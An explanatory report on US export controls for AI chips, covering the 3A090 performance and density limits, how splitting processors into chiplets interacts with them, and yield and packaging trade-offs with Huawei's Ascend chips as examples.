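# Whether chip-level export controls survive the move to chiplets

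## What do export controls on chips measure, and what is a chiplet?

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or customers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, these goods have included the processors that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The purpose, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces.

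BIS rules identify an AI processor by two measurements of the finished chip: how much arithmetic it can do per second, and how much it can do for its size. For a long time, a finished chip was usually one piece of silicon in a housing. The most powerful processors now contain several pieces, called chiplets, which one factory can make and another can join, sometimes in a different country.

### From a design to a data centre

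A processor begins as a design. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom among the leading producers of advanced chips, along with South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Engineers at these companies use specialised design software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and the German-American firm Siemens EDA. They produce a design file, usually in the GDSII format, that sets out the pattern for each layer of the circuit.

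Nvidia and many other chip designers own no factory. They send their design files to a foundry, a company that makes wafers to other companies' designs. US rules call such a company a front-end fabricator. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for Nvidia's current AI processors. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects one layer of the pattern onto a small area of the wafer, then moves to the next area and repeats. Between exposures, other machines deposit and etch material. ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of this equipment.

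The finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. It is cut into dies, each a single piece of silicon carrying one copy. A bare die cannot plug into anything, so it needs a package, the housing that connects one or more dies to each other and to a circuit board. Companies usually sell the packaged product as a chip. TSMC packages some processors itself. Other wafers go to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), which packages and tests dies made by a foundry. South Korea has both foundries and OSATs, and *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that the US rule of November 2026 affects Samsung's foundry business as well as Korean OSATs.

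Packaging can raise or lower a chip's measured performance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a package with several dies has a higher rating than any one of them. A package with a single die can have a lower rating than the die had before packaging, because manufacturers often switch off part of a die during testing and packaging.

AI processors also need memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections, and it sits beside the processor in the same package. Without it, the processor's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Traditional memory transfers 25 gigabytes a second, while modern HBM transfers 3.35 terabytes a second, according to CSIS. Outside China, only three companies make HBM in large volume. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and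 Micron, an American company, 9 percent.

Manufacturers then mount the packages on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and ship the servers to data centres, whose operators use the computing power themselves or rent it out over the internet. NVIDIA (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for its current system, Vera Rubin, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan.

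### Why processors come in pieces

A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies inside the same package. To work almost as one chip, the dies need advanced packaging, which refers to methods that lay very dense connections between them.

Rubin, the processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, is a current example, with 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* describes two large dies in one package, linked so that software can treat them as a single processor. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, the two compute dies are probably identical, and separate, smaller chiplets handle input and output, the traffic between the processor and the rest of the machine.

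The first reason for this arrangement is the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one step, which caps the size of a die. Nvidia's dies had grown close to this limit, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) attributes the company's move to several dies to it. The move came with Blackwell, the 2024 generation that preceded Rubin. Earlier Nvidia products such as the K80 also had more than one processor die on a board, but a comparatively slow switch on the board connected them. Blackwell and its successors link the dies directly.

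A second reason is yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect. Suppose a process leaves an average of one fatal defect in every 10 square centimetres, and the defects fall at random. The chance that a die of area *A* square centimetres has no fatal defect is then e^(−0.1*A*). That chance is 45 percent for a die of 8 square centimetres and 67 percent for a die half that size. A manufacturer that tests the smaller dies and pairs up the good ones therefore gets about 50 percent more processors from the same wafer, before any losses in joining them. The advantage is smaller if the manufacturer can switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest.

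Splitting a processor also lets a company make its parts on different manufacturing processes. The newest process is expensive, and the input and output circuits gain less from it than the arithmetic units do. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*, published before the launch, reported that TSMC would make Rubin's compute dies on its N3P process and the input/output die on an older one, N5B. It described Rubin as Nvidia's first chiplet design, although Blackwell already had two dies. Some writers use "chiplet design" only for packages whose dies do different jobs.

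### Licences, and chips made abroad

An export licence is permission from BIS for a given transaction. A licence may be required for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer between two parties within one foreign country. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, which BIS looks up by number in a control list, the destination, and the parties. A party can matter because it is on BIS's Entity List, which names companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, or because of where it is headquartered. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a licence for a controlled AI chip that a German company could buy without one.

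BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, such as a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. The strictest treatment generally applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

Most advanced processors are made outside the United States, and US rules reach them through the foreign direct product rule. In the cases BIS specifies, a foreign-made chip needs a licence if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that nobody can produce advanced chips without US technology, software and tools, so the rule covers the leading foundries in Taiwan and South Korea.

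### What 3A090 measures

Entry 3A090 of the control list covers advanced computing chips. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain them.

The main measurement is total processing performance (TPP). AI models consist largely of matrix multiplication, which a processor carries out as a long series of multiply-accumulate operations: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

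TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

where MAC_TOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from lowering the score by moving to longer, slower numbers, or from inflating it with shorter ones. Where a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Shortcuts that skip over zeros in the data do not.

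The second measurement is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes the area of every logic die made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which manufacturers generally use at 16 nanometres and below. CSET, citing a November 2023 BIS briefing, says the whole die counts, including its built-in memory, but separate HBM stacks do not. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 5.92 if its applicable area is about 270 square millimetres, and a lower density if the area is larger.

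Officials added density to the rules because a limit on TPP alone let buyers train a large model on a greater number of weaker chips. In CSET's reading, they wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 to cover those chips, but that would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre products. Density separates newer, more efficient chips from older ones of similar TPP.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
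|---|---|---|
| .a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| .b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's tests. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, which need an ordinary export licence. Paragraph .b covers chips just below that level. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send those chips to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres are controlled only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, and then under the same notification procedure. Paragraph .c covers HBM sold separately. HBM packaged with a processor counts as part of that processor.

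### The rules since 2022

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires a licence to send China chips that have both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second.
- 17 October 2023: BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announces the end of the connection-speed test, the new density test, and licensing for more countries and for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
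- 2 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brings in controls on HBM and extends US reach over foreign-made chipmaking equipment.
- 16 January 2025: the foundry due diligence rule takes effect, with a presumption that certain advanced logic dies are 3A090.a chips until shown otherwise.
- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens a case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000.
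- 19 November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends licensing to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries, and to chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Nvidia quickly got around the connection-speed test by slowing the links on two of its processors while leaving their computing power largely intact. It sold them in China as the A800 and H800 until the 2023 rule restricted them.

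The January 2026 change, by contrast, left the limits of 3A090 where they were and altered how BIS reviews some licence applications. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify for the new review, if their memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the applicant meets further conditions. Both remain 3A090.a chips and still need a licence, but BIS no longer starts from a presumption of denial. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the TPP of Nvidia's best processor in their data was 23.6 times that of the best one it could export under the 2025 rules, and 3.54 times once the US government had agreed to H200 sales.

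The November 2026 rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The new rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and sets the data-centre threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

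### The dispute over chiplets

Critics of chip-level limits argue that they fail once the parts of a processor are shipped separately. A die that falls below every limit can leave a foundry as an uncontrolled item and become part of a controlled product elsewhere. BIS described this problem in January 2025, saying that when a foundry does not control the final packaging, its dies can be diverted and "later packaged into products that exceed" the limits of 3A090. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) raises the related possibility that companies could get around the controls by using advanced packaging to group several chips made with older processes.

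The opposing view is that the rules closed this gap at the start, in October 2022. CSET explains that exporters must calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by combining chiplets that are each below the limits, because the limits apply to the assembled product.

CSET describes how the law classifies an existing product. BIS is concerned with an earlier stage, when a foundry has a die and must rely largely on its customer's word about what the die will become. CSET also reports that foundries lack the technology to screen incoming design files for TPP and density.

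## Does splitting a processor into smaller dies take it below the limits?

Splitting a processor into small enough dies takes each die below the limits, but only until they are joined. Nvidia's H100, the company's leading AI processor when the controls began, would have to be split into at least ten equal dies for each to fall outside 3A090. Joining two of those dies would produce a controlled chip again. Whether the controls apply therefore depends on whether the dies cross a border before or after they are joined.

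### How the rules count several dies

TPP is a sum. In its 2023 rule, BIS instructs exporters to calculate the figure for every processing unit on an integrated circuit and add the results:

TPP = TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ

The regulations call a chip an "integrated circuit", a term that covers more than a single piece of silicon. Entry 3A090 refers exporters to a note under an older entry, 3A001.a, for examples of integrated circuits. That note already included "multichip integrated circuits" in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* of about 2001. A package with several processor dies is therefore one integrated circuit, and its TPP is the total for all the dies.

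CSET extends the sum to a whole circuit board because it reads the definition of an integrated circuit as including several packages bonded to the same board. BIS has described its entries more narrowly, writing in a 2023 reply to a commenter that 3A090 and 4A090 control items by "the performance of a single chip". It contrasted them with 4A003, an older entry for computers, under which several chips are measured together. Nvidia's sales also fit the narrower description. It sold the H20, a processor it made for China after the 2023 rule, on boards of eight with a combined TPP of about 19,000, almost four times the main limit. So the sum clearly applies to dies in one package, but less clearly to separately packaged chips on a board.

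A commenter asked BIS to exempt boards and computers from 4A090 if they contain only one 3A090 chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then get around the limits by building controlled chips into larger products.

### Why BIS replaced the connection-speed test

BIS dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, after Nvidia had got around it with the A800 and H800. BIS had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Later use of the H800 supports that conclusion. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on a few thousand H800s for its models and used software techniques to make up for the slower links.

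One of BIS's replies to commenters in the 2023 rule states that the limit remains, but the new control text contains no such limit.

The 2022 link-speed test would not have covered small chiplets, even though chiplets need very fast connections to their neighbours. The test applied only to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and a small die falls well short of that.

BIS designed the performance density test with buyers in mind who connect many weaker finished chips in a data centre. The same reasoning applies to manufacturers who connect dies in a package, but the test works less well there because the dies can be much smaller than finished chips.

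The result also depends on which silicon counts toward the area. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), exporters leave out any chiplet with older, flat transistors. When one logic die sits on top of another, the full area of both counts, so stacking two dies gives the same density as placing them side by side.

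### Cutting up an H100

The H100 is a useful test case because it has only one processor die, which measures 814 square millimetres and carries 80 billion transistors. Nvidia rates the fastest version at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros, which the rules ignore. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

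Now suppose a designer divides a processor with TPP *T* and area *A* into *n* equal pieces. Each piece has a TPP of *T*/*n* and an area of *A*/*n*. Its density is

(*T*/*n*) ÷ (*A*/*n*) = *T*/*A*

which is the density of the original. Cutting lowers the TPP of each piece and leaves the density unchanged.

| Number of pieces | Area of each (mm²) | TPP of each | Density of each | Status of one piece |
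|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 814 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, by TPP alone |
| 2 | 407 | 7,900 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, by TPP alone |
| 4 | 204 | 3,950 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, by density |
| 9 | 90 | 1,756 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, by density |
| 10 | 81 | 1,580 | 19.4 | Outside 3A090 |

Splitting a processor with a TPP of 15,800 in half leaves each piece above the TPP limit of 4,800. Quarters are below that limit but still above 1,600, and their density is more than three times the 5.92 limit. Splitting it into ten brings each piece's TPP under 1,600, where no density test in 3A090 applies. A package of two of these pieces has a TPP of 3,160 and a density of 19.4, so it falls under 3A090.a. A package of all ten has the full TPP of 15,800.

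The example leaves out the extra circuits that real chiplets need to communicate with one another. These circuits take up area and lower the density a little, but an H100-class design is so far above the density limits that no row of the table would change. The joined chiplets would also lose some performance compared with a single die, but their TPP need not fall, because the rules count theoretical peak performance.

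A seller might need only four pieces instead of ten, because 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS added this exclusion to keep the limits from covering more and more consumer chips as those chips improve. A quarter of an H100 has a TPP of 3,950, so a seller who could pass it off as a gaming die would not need a licence. CSET reports that BIS and compliance lawyers check public marketing material and look for data-centre features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket. A die made to order for one customer may have no marketing material. BIS addressed this in January 2025 by presuming that certain advanced logic dies exported by foundries or packaging companies are 3A090.a chips and are intended for data centres.

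Faster processors must be split into more dies to get each one below the fixed floor of 1,600. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of Nvidia's B300, a two-die processor from 2025, at 3.54 times that of the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100. That makes about 56,000 for the B300, or 28,000 per die. A designer would have to divide the B300 into 36 pieces, 18 from each die, to get each piece below 1,600. The large dies in Nvidia's multi-die processors are therefore far above the limits even when separate. Using the gap would require a processor designed around many small dies.

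### Bare dies and unfinished wafers

All this assumes that the rules apply to a die before it is packaged, and the control list has long covered unfinished chips. Another note to 3A001.a in the 2001 Export Administration Regulations applies the limits for integrated circuits to any wafer, "finished or unfinished", whose function has been determined. A wafer that already carries a processor's circuits has a function, unlike a blank one, so an exporter could not avoid the limits in that entry by shipping the wafer before cutting or finishing it.

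That note names 3A001.a and is about two decades older than 3A090, so it does not settle how 3A090 applies to wafers. BIS's 2025 rule is better evidence for dies, because it calls an unpackaged die an "integrated circuit" and applies the 3A090.a presumption when a foundry ships such dies to a chip designer or packaging company. A complete H100 die is therefore controlled even without its package. A die that is one tenth of an H100 is also an integrated circuit, but the numerical limits alone would not control it.

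In practice, the foundry may not know a die's TPP. The rules define TPP by the highest rate theoretically possible, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its product literature. A bare die for a private customer may have no such literature. In 2025 BIS acknowledged that performance is hard to assess from a design file, and that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing the file.

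A die can also exceed the limits when the final product does not, if the manufacturer disables part of the die during packaging. Because the foundry ships the die before that step, a strict reading of the rules would require a licence for the die but not for the chip made from it.

### Where the dies are joined

Suppose TSMC makes the ten small dies in Taiwan for a customer who wants the finished processor in China. Under the numerical limits, there are three possible outcomes:

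- **TSMC joins the dies in Taiwan.** The product that leaves for China has a TPP of 15,800 and needs a licence.
- **A packaging company in Malaysia joins them.** The dies travel from Taiwan to Malaysia below the limits. The finished processor needs a licence to go on to China, and the packaging company has to recognise what it has made.
- **A company in China joins them.** The dies enter China below the limits, and nothing above the limits crosses a border.

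US rules can still apply after the dies reach China, since a transfer between two parties inside the country may need a licence. But BIS is unlikely to detect such a transfer, and there may be no transfer if the company that joins the dies also uses the processor.

A foundry that knew about the plan would be taking a legal risk. CSET notes that companies are liable when they know of a violation or know that one is likely. The law therefore narrows the gap that the arithmetic leaves, but the gap remains open when the customer conceals its purpose and the foundry has no reason to suspect it.

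The October 2022 rules restricted supplies to factories in China that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explains that this restriction covered the building where fabrication at the restricted technology level takes place, but not later assembly, testing or packaging that leaves the technology level unchanged. Joining ten dies during packaging gives the product ten times the TPP of each die without changing the process that made their transistors.

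In its January 2025 warning about foundries, BIS gave the example of a customer who orders a die with just under 50 billion transistors, the number at which BIS told foundries at the time to be suspicious. The customer then hires a separate company to build the die into a package above the 3A090 limits. BIS responded with a presumption that depends partly on the estimated transistor count of the whole package, so a low TPP alone does not exempt a small die.

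### Lowering density with more silicon

A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same computing power over a larger area. This helps only below a TPP of 4,800, because any data-centre chip at or above that level falls under 3A090.a whatever its density.

One example is Nvidia's H20, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as designed mainly for export. Their figures imply a TPP of about 2,370. Nvidia used a die the size of the H100's and gave it about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, for a density of about 2.9. Both numbers are just under a limit. At a TPP of 2,400, a density of 1.6 would have been enough to put the chip under 3A090.b. Below 2,400 the relevant density limit is 3.2, which the same computing power on a die smaller than about 740 square millimetres would have exceeded. The limits thus gave Nvidia a reason to use a large die where a smaller one could have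 done the same arithmetic. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 anyway.

Older manufacturing processes lower density as well, because they fit fewer transistors into each square millimetre. John Lorenz, an analyst at Yole Intelligence, estimated for the journalist Junko Yoshida that the 80 billion transistors needed for an H100 equivalent would cover about 3,000 square millimetres if made by SMIC, a Shanghai foundry. He called that size "outrageous" for a die. A lithography machine can expose only a much smaller area in one step, so a manufacturer would have to divide the design among several dies.

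If that design somehow matched the H100's TPP of 15,800, its density would be about 5.3, below the 5.92 limit. The complete processor would still fall under 3A090.a because of its TPP. But a quarter of it would have a TPP of 3,950 and the same density, which would put it in 3A090.b, whereas a quarter of the real H100 falls under 3A090.a. For an order from a foundry outside China, using the older process would therefore move each die into a less strictly controlled category, but it would require almost four times as much silicon.

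Adding idle silicon to the package is a cruder way to get the same effect. BIS ruled out the cheapest version by excluding dies with planar transistors from the area. Idle dies with non-planar transistors would presumably count if they contain logic, but the designer would need a lot of them. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 needs more than 794 square millimetres of qualifying silicon to fall outside 3A090.a, and more than 2,938 to fall outside 3A090 altogether. Some ordinary chiplet designs already benefit a little from this rule, because a separate input/output die made on an older but still non-planar process adds to the area while contributing little or nothing to TPP.

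### Products cut to fit a limit, and a limit cut to fit products

Nvidia's next proposal for China closely resembled the splitting example. Press reports in August 2025 described the B30A, a single-die Blackwell processor with about half the computing power of the two-die B300. Removing one of two identical dies halves both TPP and area, so the density stays the same. The B30A would have had a TPP of about 28,000, nearly six times the 3A090.a limit. Unlike the H20, it would have needed a licence for China under the published limits, and Nvidia would have needed the government to change its licensing policy.

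The government did change the policy in January 2026, but only for older products. It set the limits for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, apparently to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X is just below both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

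The B30A would have exceeded this threshold only on computing power. With half of the B300's memory, its bandwidth would have been about 4,000 gigabytes a second, well under the limit. But Nvidia would have had to switch off just over a quarter of the die's computing power to bring its TPP below 21,000.

Even that would not have been enough, because BIS attached conditions beyond the numerical limits. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the chip had to be commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excluded models designed only for export. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips and confirm that they performed as the exporter stated. The application also had to give the speed of the chip's connections, the measurement BIS had removed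 from 3A090 in 2023, although the policy set no limit on that speed.

The new review covered only direct exports from the United States. Shipments of the same chips to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial. These conditions make it much harder to tailor a product to the limit, but they affect only sellers who apply for a licence. A customer who has small dies made abroad and joins them in China never submits a finished chip for testing.

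## How close do joined dies come to one large chip?

Two large dies made on an advanced process can work almost as well as one die of twice the size if the link between them is fast enough. Dies made on an older process can reach the same rated computing power, but only with much more silicon and electricity. Some critics of chip-level limits treat these two results as equivalent.

### The claim that packaging can replace advanced manufacturing

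*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, presents advanced packaging as a way for China to "design around" US technology. Its strongest statement, quoted in Reinsch's CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, is that chiplets can be built into systems that perform like leading-edge chips "without any access to the advanced manufacturing technology required to make such chips". The evidence needs a close look because two equipment makers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report, and their industry loses sales when the controls expand.

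The column gives three examples. The Chinese company YMTC joined dies to make a cutting-edge flash memory chip in 2022, Huawei began exploring stacked designs the same year, and the Jasminer X4 cryptocurrency chip has its logic bonded directly to memory. The two finished products are a memory chip and a chip that repeats one kind of calculation. Training a large AI model is harder to divide because the processors must keep exchanging intermediate results. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which communication took 30 to 45 percent of training time.

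### What joining costs

The first limitation is bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross the link between dies each second. Two dies work best as one processor when each can read the other's memory about as fast as its own. Nvidia rates the link between Blackwell's two dies at 10 terabytes a second, counting both directions, more than the 8 terabytes a second that the processor's HBM delivers.

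Huawei's leading AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also has two dies, but the link between them is much slower. Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei, put its speed at up to 540 gigabytes a second. The memory attached to each die delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, so the link has only about a sixth of the two memories' combined bandwidth. Programmers therefore treat the dies largely as separate processors. When Huawei engineers ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on these chips, they gave each die its own "expert", a part of the model that handles only some of the input.

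The link also adds delay. Hu and colleagues measured 0.2 microseconds for one 910C die to reach the other's memory. A processor running at 1.5 billion cycles a second goes through 300 cycles in that time. With more dies, some data must cross several links. In a two-by-five grid where dies connect only to their direct neighbours, data travelling between opposite corners crosses five links.

Moving data takes much less energy inside a package than between racks. UCIe, an industry standard for chiplet links, has a target of 0.25 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for advanced packaging. Nvidia gives 1.3 picojoules per bit for the link between its processors and the central processor beside them. At those rates, moving Blackwell's 10 terabytes (80 trillion bits) a second would take between 20 and 104 watts, in a processor that uses more than 1,000. Sending the same data between racks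 would take about 100 optical modules of 800 gigabits a second, which would use 1,500 watts at a typical 15 watts each.

Each die also needs extra circuits for its links. The four dies of AMD's first Epyc server processor total 852 square millimetres. AMD estimated that a single-die version would have taken 777, so splitting the design added about 10 percent to the area.

Finally, some packages fail. If each die has a 99 percent chance of surviving the joining step, a ten-die package has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, chance of surviving it. At 95 percent per die, that falls to about 60 percent, and each failure can waste the good dies and the HBM in the package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that 80 percent of Ascend 910C packages work. Large packages also warp as they heat up, because their materials expand by different amounts. In 2024, Nvidia had to correct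 a flaw that had lowered Blackwell's yield, and press reports traced it to this kind of mismatch.

### What smaller dies save

The main saving comes from yield. Take a wafer 300 millimetres across and two die sizes: 814 square millimetres, the size of an H100, and 81, about a tenth of that. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter *d* is

dies per wafer = π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

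where *A* is the area of the die. The second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. The formula gives 63 large dies or 798 small ones, enough for almost 80 processors of ten dies each. Small dies therefore have an advantage even on a perfect wafer, because they waste less of the edge.

As before, the share of good dies is e^(−*DA*). Here *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die area in square centimetres. At *D* = 0.1, 44 percent of the large dies and 92 percent of the small ones are good.

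Real manufacturers do better than this with large dies because they can switch off faulty parts. A full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on. The table therefore assumes that the maker can rescue any large die with one or two defects. It assumes that small dies with defects can't be rescued, and that each small die has a 1 percent chance of ruining the package when joined.

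| Fatal defects per cm² | Perfect large dies | Usable large dies, with rescue | Perfect small dies | Working ten-die processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 60 | 736 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 35 | 626 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 | 532 | 48 |

*Output of one 300 mm wafer.*

When defects are few, splitting the processor adds little to output if defective large dies can be salvaged. If the links add 10 percent to the area of each small die, the 67 processors in the first row fall to about 60, no more than the single-die design yields. In the last row, the same increase in area leaves about 42 processors, three times as many as the single-die design yields.

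Splitting a processor into smaller dies improves yield more for a manufacturer with a high defect density, because the ratio of the small die's yield to the large die's, before any defective dies are salvaged, is e^(*D*(*A* − *a*)). Here *D* is the defect density, and *A* and *a* are the areas of the large and small dies, so the ratio grows exponentially with *D*. A company with TSMC's yields splits its processors mainly to get past the reticle limit or to mix processes. For a company that relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, a large processor may be worth making only if it is split.

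SMIC does not publish its defect density. Epoch AI uses the example of a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies are good, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent good at 800 square millimetres. That density is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, close to the middle row of the table. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* gives a lower yield estimate for an earlier Huawei phone processor, with fewer than half the chips usable, compared with about 90 percent at leading firms. For a die of similar size, a 50 percent yield means about 0.5 defects per square centimetre.

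### Huawei's multi-die processors

Huawei has moved to smaller dies, which is consistent with these figures. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 910C at two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei reportedly obtained many of these dies from TSMC through an intermediary. The 910C's 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, that reduction would raise the share of defect-free dies from 18 to 35 percent. The 950 package also holds two smaller dies for input and output. Its compute dies share a cache, unlike the weakly linked dies of the 910C.

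Huawei lost computing power by using smaller dies. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, rated the Ascend 950 at one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The chip's TPP is therefore about 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the older 910C, although the 950 has faster connections to other chips and handles more number formats.

The H100 has almost the same amount of processor silicon as the Ascend 950, but its TPP of 15,800 is nearly twice as high. The joint between dies cannot explain the gap, because TPP measures only theoretical peak speed. The difference must come from how densely the foundry packs the transistors on each die, how fast they switch and how the designers arranged them.

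According to Epoch AI, the process TSMC uses for Rubin, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead until 2030.

Huawei still plans to double its computing power per chip with each generation. The two versions of its next processor, the Ascend 960, are due in the first and third quarters of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950. If so, most of the doubling has to come from more silicon in the package. Four compute dies of the present size would be enough, but each processor would need twice as much good silicon, and the package could fail in more ways.

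### Linking packages by network

Huawei makes up for weaker processors mainly by connecting more of them. The Chinese industry calls the result a supernode, a group of processors on a network fast enough for software to use them as one machine. Xu said in 2025 that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for "a relatively long time" and that Huawei's answer was to build larger systems. Other Chinese companies have also built supernodes. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major computing vendor showed one at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

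A supernode needs no advanced packaging beyond what is already inside each processor, so its performance is weak evidence of how well dies can be joined. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented supernode, which links 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Hu and colleagues measured how quickly one die in the system can reach memory elsewhere.

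| Where the memory is | Delay (microseconds) | Bandwidth in one direction (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Other die in the same package | 0.2 | 210 |
| Another processor in the same server | 0.7 | 170 |
| Another server | 2.1 | 150 |

Data from another server takes ten times as long to arrive as data from the neighbouring die, but the bandwidth is only 29 percent lower. The difference in bandwidth is this small partly because Huawei's network is fast and partly because the link inside the package is slow. Zuo and colleagues, who also work mostly at Huawei, reported a bandwidth loss of under 3 percent in going from one server to another, but the loss is 12 percent in the later measurements.

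Huawei's system runs trained models well. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens (pieces of words) a second per processor while DeepSeek-R1 was generating answers. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 for each of its Nvidia H800s. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's is an average from a live service. The result also isn't evidence of what SMIC can make, if TSMC did make many of the dies.

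Training has gone less smoothly. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. Poor software may have been as much to blame as the hardware. By July 2026, Hu and colleagues were training a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 512 Ascend dies, and their communication software made training up to 1.4 times as fast. Better software can therefore reduce the difficulty, but programmers still have more communication to manage when a system uses many weak processors.

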